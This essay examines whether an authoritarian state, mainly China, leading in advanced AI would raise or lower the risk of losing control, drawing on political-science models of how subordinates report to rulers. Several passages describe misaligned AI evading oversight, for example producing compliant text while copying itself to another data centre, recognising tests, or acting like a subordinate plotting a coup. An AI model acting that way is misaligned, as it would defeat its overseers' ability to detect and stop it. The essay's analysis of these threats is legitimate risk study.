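# If an Authoritarian State Led in Advanced AI: What It Would Mean for the Risk of Losing Control

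## The question and the terms it depends on

US companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, followed by Chinese companies. Many researchers worry that as AI systems improve, people could lose control of them. Would that risk be greater or smaller if an authoritarian state, most obviously China, held the lead? Many people have offered opinions, but there is very little direct evidence.

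The regime-fear argument is that rulers preoccupied with keeping power will guard strictly against AI they cannot control. Its proponents usually also cite centralised restraint, the power of one authority to halt or slow every developer in a country. The opposing argument rests on the dictator's information problem, which is that subordinates who fear punishment tend to keep bad news from a ruler. A further worry is value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be changed.

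Much of the open debate has taken place on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In 2025 a poster there started the thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG is the US government, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people). The poster complained that prominent Americans in the field treat it as an axiom that CCP AGI would be worse. One reply distinguished two questions that people tend to conflate: whether a country's laboratories are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence, and what its leaders would do with one. In June 2026 the essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* discussed rogue AI as a separate topic. After hearing Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, on a podcast, its author ended up "much more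 ambivalent" about who should win.

### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers meant it to have. It can arise because developers shape a model's behaviour through training and cannot fully predict the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this happens. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them but got no more answers right. A model may also learn the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

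Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Misalignment makes this more likely, but either can occur without the other. Strong enough safety measures may keep an unaligned system under control, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) stresses that control can also be lost without misalignment. For instance, people might hand decisions over to AI bit by bit until nobody can follow or reverse them. The dispute about autocracies is mostly about active loss of control, in which a system works against the people overseeing it.

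Nobody knows how likely loss of control is. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, so they are already out of date. There are also no base rates for comparing AI disasters under different kinds of government.

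Deliberate misuse by a government is different from loss of control. A government that uses AI to track dissidents still controls the AI. Uuk and colleagues define a system as aligned with a party if it pursues that party's intended objectives. By that definition, a model that picks out protesters for the secret police, as its developers intended, is aligned with those developers, even though it harms the protesters. Much of the case against a Chinese lead is about misuse, and whether someone accepts that part doesn't determine whether they should think China more likely to lose control. Misuse does become loss of control in one case, when someone instructs an AI system to escape human oversight and it succeeds.

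### Kinds of autocracy, and where China belongs

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections. Of the many kinds of autocracy, two are relevant here. Under party-based rule, an organised party limits the leader and manages promotion and succession. Under personalist rule, one leader controls appointments and policy with few checks from party, army or courts. The difference matters for AI because a leader whose colleagues can contradict him, and perhaps replace him, has some protection against his own mistakes.

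Scholars agree that China is an autocracy, but it is harder to say which type. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, political scientists who compiled a widely used dataset of autocratic regimes, class the People's Republic as party-based. But in 2018 China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms, and in 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader. Susan Shirk and other China specialists have described a return towards personalist rule. China is probably best described as a party-based state that has moved a good way towards personalist rule, so findings about either type apply to it only in part.

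### Who leads now

The leading state, meaning the one whose developers have the most capable AI systems, is the United States. Estimates of its lead vary with what is measured and who measures it. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are Chinese. For hacking skills alone, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported.

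In July 2026 the gap briefly seemed to have closed. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a general index of ability in early December.

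Some of China's strength also depends on American technology. Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and on American chips in overseas data centres. American companies and the US government have been closing off both. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. It also reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas computing power.

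So the question is conditional: if China led, what then?

### What else would be different if China led

A world in which China led in advanced AI would differ from ours in ways besides the leading state's form of government, and some of those differences would themselves affect the risk of losing control. Comparing today's China with today's United States therefore would not isolate the effect of authoritarian rule.

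China could take the lead in several ways. One is that American companies might slow down for safety's sake. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) worry about this case in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, and want to know what the gap would look like during such a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic computing power, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar means. If China overtook during a slowdown, American developers would already have taken the danger seriously enough to act, and Beijing would presumably know it. China would get no such warning if it took the lead through a breakthrough in chip-making. If Chinese spies stole the best American model, China would acquire whatever alignment training that model had received, but not the people who understood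 it.

The lead would also probably be narrow, at least at first, since China would be coming from behind. A narrow lead leaves little time for safety work because a pause of a few months might end it. A democracy with a narrow lead would face the same pressure. If people lost control of AI in such a world, the cause might be the closeness of the race more than the autocracy.

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Beijing might well merge the best of the Chinese developers into a state project, before or after China takes the lead. This would end the race inside the country and leave fewer laboratories to watch, but it would also remove competitors with a motive to expose each other's failures. A democracy could also bring the work into a state project, as the United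 States did with the atomic bomb.

There are therefore two questions, and they can have different answers. The first is whether the world would be more dangerous with China ahead, counting everything that would come with it. The second is how autocracy itself affects the danger when two states have equal leads, equal technical knowledge and similarly organised developers. Evidence about how autocracies behave is mainly relevant to the second. Using it to forecast the effects of a Chinese lead requires further assumptions about how China came to lead.

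### From a warning sign to a halt

Suppose a developer in the leading state has built a dangerous system, and some sign of the danger appears before it is too late. Four things must then happen.

Someone must notice the sign, which is getting harder everywhere because models may behave differently when they recognise that a prompt is a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly recognise tests.

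Someone must report it truthfully. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* says that a worried employee in China would have to report privately to the party and never to the public. That works only if the party is willing to hear such reports. A contributor to the 2025 thread said that the outside world might never learn of warnings in China. Another replied that top laboratories publish little wherever they are.

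Someone with authority must believe the report and act in time to stop the system and every copy that matters. No government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a halt in one country does not bind developers in another.

Write N for noticing, R for a truthful report, B for belief and A for action in time. The chance of a successful stop is then

P(stop) = P(N) × P(R | N) × P(B | N, R) × P(A | N, R, B)

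where the upright bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance of one step once the steps before it have succeeded. The following numbers are invented, purely to show how the formula behaves.

| Step | Invented autocracy | Invented democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reported truthfully | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Believed | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Acted on in time | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Successful stop | 0.288 | 0.192 |

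This autocracy is bad at passing on bad news but very good at acting on it, and it is more likely to stop than the democracy. It still fails to stop about seven times in ten. Centralised restraint is worth much less when bad news doesn't reach the ruler. Making the ruler's power to halt perfect, by raising it from 0.9 to 1.0, would increase the chance of a stop only to 0.32, while raising truthful reporting to the democracy's 0.8 would increase it to 0.46.

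The factors also influence one another. A leader known for shutting projects down gives their managers a reason to keep quiet, so the power that makes action more likely can also make honest reports rarer. Three independent warnings, each with a 0.288 chance of leading to a stop, would together give about a 0.64 chance of at least one stop. But if all three must pass through the same frightened official, the second and third add almost nothing. A country where bad news can also travel through the press, the courts or a rival company is more likely to have independent chances to stop, provided that someone in authority is listening.

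All this concerns what happens once a dangerous system exists. How well developers align their models in the first place is a separate matter, and it can outweigh the rest. Let *m* be the chance that a state's developers build a misaligned system which is able to escape control and has the access it needs to do so. If such a system always escapes unless someone stops it, then

P(loss of control) = *m* × (1 − P(stop))

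If *m* is 0.30 for the invented autocracy and 0.20 for the invented democracy, the autocracy loses control with probability 0.30 × 0.712, or about 0.21, and the democracy with probability 0.20 × 0.808, or about 0.16. The autocracy is then more dangerous overall, even though it is more likely to stop. With these chances of a stop, the autocracy loses its advantage once its *m* is about 13 per cent higher than the democracy's.

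Nobody knows the real numbers, but different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the chain. For *m*, the evidence is China's legal rules on what AI models may say about politics, and experiments on models trained to comply with political demands. For noticing, it is the testing that developers and regulators do. Reporting has the most evidence, with formal models of what subordinates tell a ruler, field data on Chinese officials, and histories of accidents that governments concealed. For belief, the evidence is what leaders say about AI and how leaders who decide alone have handled other technologies. For action, it is China's handling of nuclear weapons and both countries' recent conduct towards their AI companies. Statistics on disasters under different regimes cover the whole chain, so they help compare outcomes but do little to show which step failed.

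## Arguments from a ruling party's interest in staying in power

People can accept the regime-fear argument without thinking well of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the June 2026 LessWrong essay, the more obsessed with power you believe the party to be, the more you can trust it to guard against rogue AI. The argument has five premises.

1. The rulers care more about keeping power than about growth, science or public welfare.
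2. They see an AI system they cannot control as a threat to that power.
3. They would recognise such a system in time.
4. They could then stop it everywhere in the country.
5. The leaders of a democracy would be less willing to stop it, or less able.

People tend to leave out the last one. Without it, the argument shows only that an autocracy might be careful, not that it would be more careful than a democracy.

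The essay takes the idea from Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at UC San Diego. Shih discussed it in May 2025 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Patel asked why China had kept its zero-COVID policy for so long. Shih replied that the party has plenty of expertise at lower levels, but that its instinct is to preserve its power, which is a stronger aim than survival. He said the party will accept slower growth, and even deaths, to avoid a better policy that would loosen its hold on the banks or make scientists more independent.

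If Shih is right, an autocracy may have an advantage. A false alarm about an AI system wastes time and money. Rulers who care less about that waste and more about any loss of power should be willing to stop on weaker evidence.

Shih cited a speech by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang about developing brakes for AI alongside the technology. He expected the party to designate people in government agencies and companies who could stop an AI system if necessary. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already has someone who can shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. Shih knows China's political system well and the inference is reasonable, but he offered no direct evidence about DeepSeek.

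### AI as an ambitious subordinate

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictators in particular have reason to worry about powerful AI, because autocrats usually fall to their own subordinates and an AI could become one more subordinate. According to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, which supports his point about subordinates.

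Harari argues that dictatorships are much easier for an AI to take over, although a ruler who watches his generals closely might be expected to watch his AI closely too. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that even an AI that had learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a dictatorship, it would have far fewer people to win over. He thinks the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among those at the top.

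The danger Harari describes depends on the ruler trusting an AI adviser, so a suspicious ruler has some protection. But a ruler has to get information from somewhere, and one who has stopped trusting his officials may well turn to an AI. The American obstacles also offer less protection if they aren't independent. If the same few models advise congressional staff, judges' clerks and newsrooms, an AI trying to manipulate all of them would find it easier than Harari suggests.

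In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, disputes the premise that an autocracy could stop a dangerous system. Veitch points out that authoritarian states control people through threats and loyalty. An AI agent has no fear of prison, and any loyalty it shows to the party is simulated. It can also copy itself or move abroad. Veitch therefore expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

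This shows that a secret police force is not much use against software, but an autocracy can still threaten the engineers and cut the power to the data centre. The argument doesn't favour democracies either, because Veitch thinks their laws and elections will also fail to control autonomous AI.

### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists have long studied a similar problem with armies, which they call the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, but a weak army leaves him exposed to his enemies. They usually conclude that a coup is most likely when a serious threat forces the ruler to strengthen his army. McMahon and Slantchev built a mathematical model of the dilemma and found that this conclusion is wrong, or at least incomplete.

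In their model, a ruler picks a general and gives him an army. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is left in charge must then face an outside threat. Let *x* be the strength of the army under that general, *T* the strength of the threat, and 1 the strength of the ruler's own guards. A coup succeeds with probability *x*/(*x* + 1), and the general defeats the threat with probability *x*/(*x* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving the present ruler is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

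*b* × *x*/(*x* + *T*) ≥ *x*/(*x* + 1) × *x*/(*x* + *T*) − *c*

With the invented values *x* = 3, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, if the threat is also 3, loyalty is worth 0.15 to the general and a coup is worth 0.275, so he rebels. If the threat is 27, loyalty is worth only 0.03, but a coup is worth −0.025 because he would probably lose the country to the enemy straight after seizing it, so he stays loyal.

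In the model, a ruler who knows how large the threat is can always keep the general loyal. The ruler picks a general from a group that does well under the regime and, if that isn't enough, keeps the army weaker than the country's defence requires. This supports the regime-fear argument, since the ruler prefers a weak army to one that could endanger the regime.

In the model, coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler. A ruler who expects a large threat may give the general enough troops to make a coup worthwhile if the threat turns out to be small. A ruler who expects a small threat keeps the general loyal but may leave the country badly defended.

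The comparison with AI is worrying because much of what keeps the general loyal may be missing. The general has a stake in the regime, but an AI has one only if its training gave it one. The ruler in the model knows how competent the general is, whereas developers often discover what a system can do only after they have trained it. A general also has to worry about facing a foreign enemy after a coup. A misaligned AI might not care who conquers the country, so a foreign threat would give the ruler a reason to make the AI more powerful without giving the AI a reason to stay loyal. An advanced AI would also probably know more than the ruler about many things, which is the condition that produces coups in the model. All of this also applies to an elected president.

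### What the party is afraid of

Patel asked Shih what would make someone shut down an AI. Shih's example was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, faster than the censors could deal with it. That would be a failure of censorship, but an AI that was seeking power would have good reason to avoid such material. It might produce text that followed the party line perfectly while it copied itself to another data centre, and a censor checking for forbidden content would see nothing wrong.

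Shih's example fits the history of Chinese regulation. *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (The Economist, 2024) reported that, until recently, regulators worried much more about chatbots saying the wrong thing about the party than about advanced models escaping human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, dates the first hint of concern about frontier AI safety in Chinese policy to September 2021, when non-binding ethical norms from an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control. The Economist also found that Chinese experts who fear a catastrophe were gaining influence, so officials may since have learned to look for more than forbidden content. A team that can switch off a model over forbidden content could also switch it off over a safety risk, if ordered to.

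Shih mostly describes a party afraid that other people, abroad or within its own ranks, will use AI to take its power. The scenario he gives that comes closest to loss of control still begins with a hostile actor, who does something that makes an AI "take off" and undermine the party's authority. A party with this fear will restrict who may use powerful AI, and that would reduce some risks. But it may be much less suspicious of a system that its own trusted officials built and that seems to obey them.

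A ruler's fear of disloyal subordinates can even make AI more attractive to him. Shih notes that Xi Jinping has lately purged generals he had promoted himself. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) suggests that leaders of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal commanders if corruption among senior officers continues. A ruler who did this would be giving machines real authority because he was afraid of losing power.

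So far the party seems to have resisted the temptation to give AI military command. The South China Morning Post described an AI commander that Chinese researchers had put in charge of simulated wars involving every branch of the armed forces. They confined it to the laboratory because of the principle that "the Party commands the gun", which reserves command for the party's Central Military Commission. Nouwens also lists political risk among the obstacles to AI command. Shih expects the party to keep people checking what AI produces, however well the developers have trained it. The AI commander's confinement is probably the best evidence for the regime-fear argument, because the wish to keep power led people to withhold power from an AI. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, since nobody has yet needed the AI commander to win a real war.

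The party also fears falling behind the United States. Shih says that Xi cares about technology mainly as part of that competition and "wants to win". When DeepSeek became famous, the authorities encouraged companies to adopt its models as fast as possible, and Shih expected the government to fund the company heavily and help it find chips. He saw no contradiction between this support and the brakes, but the two may conflict in a close race.

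It is hard to say how strongly this fear would influence China's leaders if China were ahead. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which the balance between control and growth shifts with how China sees its technological and economic position. If leaders loosen control when they feel behind, a comfortable lead would make them more cautious, but a narrow one might not. Veitch adds that there is also domestic pressure, because a government that justifies its rule by economic growth rather than elections cannot easily give up a technology that promises growth.

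### One decider or five

Centralised restraint doesn't depend on what rulers fear. Suppose a country has five AI developers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a system that causes a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.23

Now suppose that a single authority makes the decision for the whole country. It is safer than the five developers only if its own chance of a disastrous release is below 23 per cent. The authority could therefore be four times as likely as any one of the companies to make such a release and still be slightly safer than the five together.

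The advantage shrinks if the developers tend to make the same mistakes. They hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so if one of them misses a flaw, the others may well miss it too. If all five would fail in the same circumstances, the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent, and the single authority is safer only if its own risk is below that. If half of each developer's 5 per cent comes from a flaw they all share, the total is about 14 per cent.

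If racing leads five independent developers to cut corners and doubles each one's chance of a disaster to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 41 per cent. A single authority would end the race among domestic developers but not their country's race with others. If five Chinese and five American developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent. Merging the Chinese developers into one project with a 5 per cent chance reduces the total to about 26 per cent, and most of the remaining risk comes from the American developers. The merged project might also have more computing power than any of its predecessors and build something more dangerous.

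Much then depends on how well the single authority decides. According to Shih, major decisions in China used to go to the Politburo Standing Committee, whose members were nominally equals and sometimes overruled the party leader, but Xi has moved most of them into small groups where nearly everyone ranks below him and nobody dares to disagree. Before a meeting he gets a briefing book with the policy options, and the option he chooses becomes policy. How likely he is to blunder therefore depends heavily on what his subordinates put in the book.

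Shih thinks Xi is probably better prepared than American leaders, because Chinese experts constantly brief the top leadership. Patel replied that the American system can, at least in theory, survive a leader who isn't up to the job.

China also has less centralised restraint in practice than the calculation assumes. Beijing has the power to halt whole industries and has done so before. But according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, Chinese experts complain that the rollout of AI is fragmented and poorly coordinated, and they blame Beijing's push for speed. A government that cannot keep track of where AI is running would struggle to switch it all off. A democracy could also centralise restraint, though less easily than an autocracy, by passing a law that gave one agency the power to halt every developer.

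### Two overall comparisons

Besides Shih's account, the June 2026 essay, whose author ended up close to indifferent between the two powers, cites signs that China will put other goals ahead of AI progress. Beijing was turning away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted its ban on selling them, and it was publicising court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. American companies, by contrast, ignored a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause.

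These signs are weaker evidence than they seem. Turning away American chips helps China's own chip industry, and protecting jobs helps prevent unrest. They show that the government is willing to slow AI for things it already cares about, but not whether loss of control is one of them. The author also had doubts, and expected officials posted inside AI companies to ignore a problem or patch it superficially to avoid looking like troublemakers.

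In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. He expects a Chinese lead to significantly reduce the chances of solving alignment in time. He argues that most work on misalignment has come from the West and that far fewer people in China understand the problem deeply. He also expects that a Chinese lead would be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly, whereas the United States might have a large enough lead to slow down at the crucial moment, though he doubts it would. He thinks state control might reduce racing between China's developers, but that the effect is fairly weak.

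Little of this is specific to autocracy. Democracies can also face the pressure of a narrow lead, and OscarD attributes the shortage of Chinese safety researchers partly to the West's general lead in AI research, so the shortage might shrink if China took the lead.

The LessWrong essay and OscarD disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the essay is mostly about whether a government would stop a dangerous system, while OscarD is mostly concerned with whether developers would build one.

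## Models and field data on what officials report upward

A ruler cannot halt a dangerous AI project he has not heard about, however much he would fear it. The most serious difficulty for the regime-fear argument is therefore probably the dictator's information problem, which economists and political scientists have studied for decades. Some of the best data come from China.

### Fear that looks like loyalty

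*The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), by the economist Ronald Wintrobe, is the classic statement of the problem. People who fear a ruler praise him whether or not they support him, so he cannot tell who supports him and who is only afraid. The more power he has to punish them, the less he can learn from their praise. In Wintrobe's account, rulers respond partly by buying the loyalty of key supporters, paying them more than they could expect under anyone else.

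Timur Kuran, another economist, uses the term preference falsification for hiding one's real views under social pressure. In his theory, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak out before that person will. Suppose ten engineers at a laboratory all privately think a model is dangerous, and their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first speaks up, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. If one of the engineers with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 1 instead, that engineer would join the first, a third would join them, and so on until nine of the ten had spoken. Their managers would then hear nine objections instead of one, even though the engineers' private opinions are the same in both cases.

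Wintrobe and Kuran were mostly interested in political support, and reporting that an AI model behaves oddly is not inherently disloyal. Such a report becomes risky when it implies that a powerful person's project has failed.

### Why a ruler may prefer a mediocre adviser

Rulers can make the problem worse through the people they appoint. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, modelled a ruler whose chief adviser might join a plot against him. The logic, slightly simplified, is this:

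1. Some plots would succeed if the adviser joined them, and others would fail anyway.
2. An able adviser can tell which are which, but a mediocre one cannot.
3. If a plot fails, the ruler survives and punishes the adviser who joined it. If it succeeds, the ruler is no longer there to punish anyone.
4. Threats therefore keep the mediocre adviser loyal, since he might pick a doomed plot. They do not deter the able adviser, who joins only plots that will succeed.
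5. A ruler who expects dangerous plots is safer with the mediocre adviser, and the price is bad advice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adviser gets 1 for joining a successful plot, −2 for joining a failed one and 0.2 for staying loyal. If half of all plots are strong enough to succeed, a mediocre adviser who joined one could expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so he stays loyal. An able adviser joins only a strong plot and gets 1 instead of 0.2, so even a punishment ten times harsher would not deter him. But if only one plot in a hundred is strong, the ruler risks little by hiring the able adviser and gets better advice. This is why Egorov and Sonin expect weak and vulnerable rulers to make the worst appointments.

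Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. Able people have better prospects than others if the ruler falls, so they have less reason to work hard to keep him in power.

In a later model, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin describe how the problem can grow. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a ruler but makes losing power later worse for him. He therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and he makes more mistakes. Egorov and Sonin think this can happen even in highly institutionalised autocracies, which is relevant to China.

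These models show that a rational ruler could end up badly informed, but not how often that happens. Sonin himself called the first one a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013). Xi Jinping's purges suggest that he worries about loyalty, but according to Victor Shih, experts brief China's top leaders constantly. No government can build a frontier model with mediocre engineers, so if the trade-off between loyalty and competence affects Chinese AI, it will probably affect the officials who supervise the engineers and who would have to understand a warning and pass it on.

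### What five layers do to a warning

Even fairly honest officials can lose a warning if enough of them have to handle it. Suppose a report must pass through five layers, and each passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A second, independent channel with five equally reliable layers raises the chance of hearing the news at least once to

1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55

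Cutting the original channel to three layers would do almost as well (0.51), and keeping all five layers but improving each to 0.9 would do slightly better (0.59).

A ruler who knows about the filter can allow for it. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a project has a serious problem, and that somebody at the bottom would certainly notice it. If no report reaches him through the single channel, he should lower his estimate only to about 7 per cent. He could lower it to zero if his officials were perfectly reliable. The regime-fear argument works best for a ruler suspicious enough to reason this way, because he won't take silence as proof that all is well.

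The 0.8 is invented, of course, and real officials do not treat all bad news alike.

### What Chinese officials passed on

In December 2014 someone leaked the emails of a Communist Party propaganda department in a south central Chinese prefecture, the level of government below a province. Part of the department's job was to collect citizens' online complaints and report them to the province. The archive contained both the reports that went to the province and the ones that stayed in the prefecture, so Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, could see what officials had left out, which researchers almost never can. After removing exact duplicates, they counted 1,412 complaints for January to November 2014, of which the department had sent 590 to the province.

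| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture itself | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

A county had ties if at least two of the prefecture's leaders came from there or had worked there. The pattern held when Pan and Chen controlled for other explanations, such as the number of people affected, the tone of the complaint, and whether the province was responsible for the matter. Some of the controls also gave worrying results. Complaints that affected more than one household were 46 percentage points less likely to be reported upward than individual ones, and the most negative complaints were 51 points less likely than the most positive.

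The department hid complaints mainly by leaving them out of its reports. Most of them stayed online for anyone to read, on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. The omissions were hard to punish because the department was still sending regular reports, as the rules required. Its head also had more reason to please the prefecture's leaders than to please the provincial propaganda department, because the leaders controlled promotions there. By December 2016, Xi's anti-corruption campaign had not reached any of the prefecture's officials, and the party secretary had been promoted.

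This evidence comes from one prefecture, but it was about average economically, and 83 per cent of the 54 others that Pan and Chen sampled had leaders with similar career incentives. The emails could be forged, although the size and complexity of the archive make that very unlikely. The province may have heard about the missing complaints by telephone or from another department, and some of the accusations may have been false.

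The most important finding for AI is that the department was more than twice as likely to pass on bad news about counties its bosses had no ties to (50 per cent) as bad news about its bosses (22 per cent). A sign of misalignment could be either kind of news. A laboratory's managers might be eager to report a fault in a rival's model, but if they had already certified their own model as safe, a sign that it was misaligned would be evidence against them. If the first of five layers passes on a warning with probability 0.22 and the other four with probability 0.8 each, the warning reaches the top only about 9 per cent of the time.

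*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, by Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017), examines how Chinese officials reported accident deaths. Under a programme that began in 2004, each province received "death ceilings" for various kinds of accident, and exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. If officials had reported honestly, about as many provinces should have ended up just above a ceiling as just below it. Fisman and Wang found that reported deaths instead bunched just below the ceilings in every category of accident, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures.

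The ceilings may still have saved lives. Reported accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, though manipulation could explain some of that fall too.

If a regulator set a maximum score on a test of dangerous AI capabilities, many models would probably score just below it. This would be true in a democracy too, because a company that might have to cancel a product launch has as much reason to manipulate a score as an official who might lose a promotion.

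### Remedies

Autocrats know that their subordinates hide things. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that this is why they set up petition systems and commission opinion polls that only officials may read. They want to know what the public thinks without letting the public find out.

Petitions and complaints put pressure on local officials. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, ran an online experiment across 2,103 Chinese counties. About a third of county governments responded to an ordinary request for help, and considerably more responded when the request included a threat to complain to higher levels. Local officials evidently fear their superiors' attention, but their superiors may not end up better informed, because the easiest way to stop a complaint from going higher is to deal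 with it locally.

Leaders can also read what people post in public. Pan and Chen cite research by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, who found that posts on the Chinese social network Weibo that linked named officials to corruption predicted later corruption charges. But monitoring posts on this scale takes resources that provinces often lack, and the national system Beijing was building at the time would reach only down to the prefectures.

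Secret reports bypass some layers of the bureaucracy. Under the Qing dynasty, senior local officials could write to the emperor in confidential memorials. *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing* (Miao, Noe and Yan, 2024) studies memorials about natural disasters and treats reporting as a strategic choice, in which an official considers both the risk of retaliation and what he could gain by colluding with the people he might expose. Today, journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, similarly write internal reports for leaders. Confidentiality protects the sender from the public but not from colleagues who can guess who wrote the report.

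Inspection teams of central officials make surprise visits to see for themselves, and the party's discipline inspection commissions can punish a department that fails to pass on information. Pan and Chen think the risk of punishment is fairly low when a department has only left something out, and the leaked emails support this view.

China's press has some freedom to expose local officials. Lingua Sinica, which covers Chinese-language media, describes an investigation by the newspaper *Southern Weekly* into township leaders who held gambling sessions in the local police station and pressured someone named Wang to file false expense claims to pay for their banquets. The reporters used family interviews and phone records. But township leaders are among the most junior Chinese officials, and it is hard to imagine the newspaper publishing a similar investigation of a national AI project.

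### Repression and AI's training data

Writers disagree about whether AI could free autocrats from relying on officials' reports. Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning could turn autocrats' wish to concentrate all information in one place from a handicap into a decisive advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued that AI could instead feed rulers' delusions. Officials doctor the data that affect their careers, and a model trained on those data learns the officials' version of events. If it then recommends more of a failing policy, the same officials report another success, and their reports go into the next round of training. Democracies can get caught in such loops too, but critics there have more chances to break them. Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims", a fair description because it offered little evidence.

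In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that people under repression censor themselves, so the data they produce contain less of what the state wants its AI to recognise. Farrell describes how Yang tested this by scoring 10 million Weibo posts with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. AI censorship became less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the drop in accuracy was larger during crises, when people reveal what they really think. Adding more data of the same kind barely helped, but adding Chinese speakers' posts from Twitter, which Beijing didn't censor, helped significantly. The Carnegie Endowment adds that people keep inventing new puns and euphemisms to get past the censors, which makes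 the shortage of useful domestic data harder to overcome.

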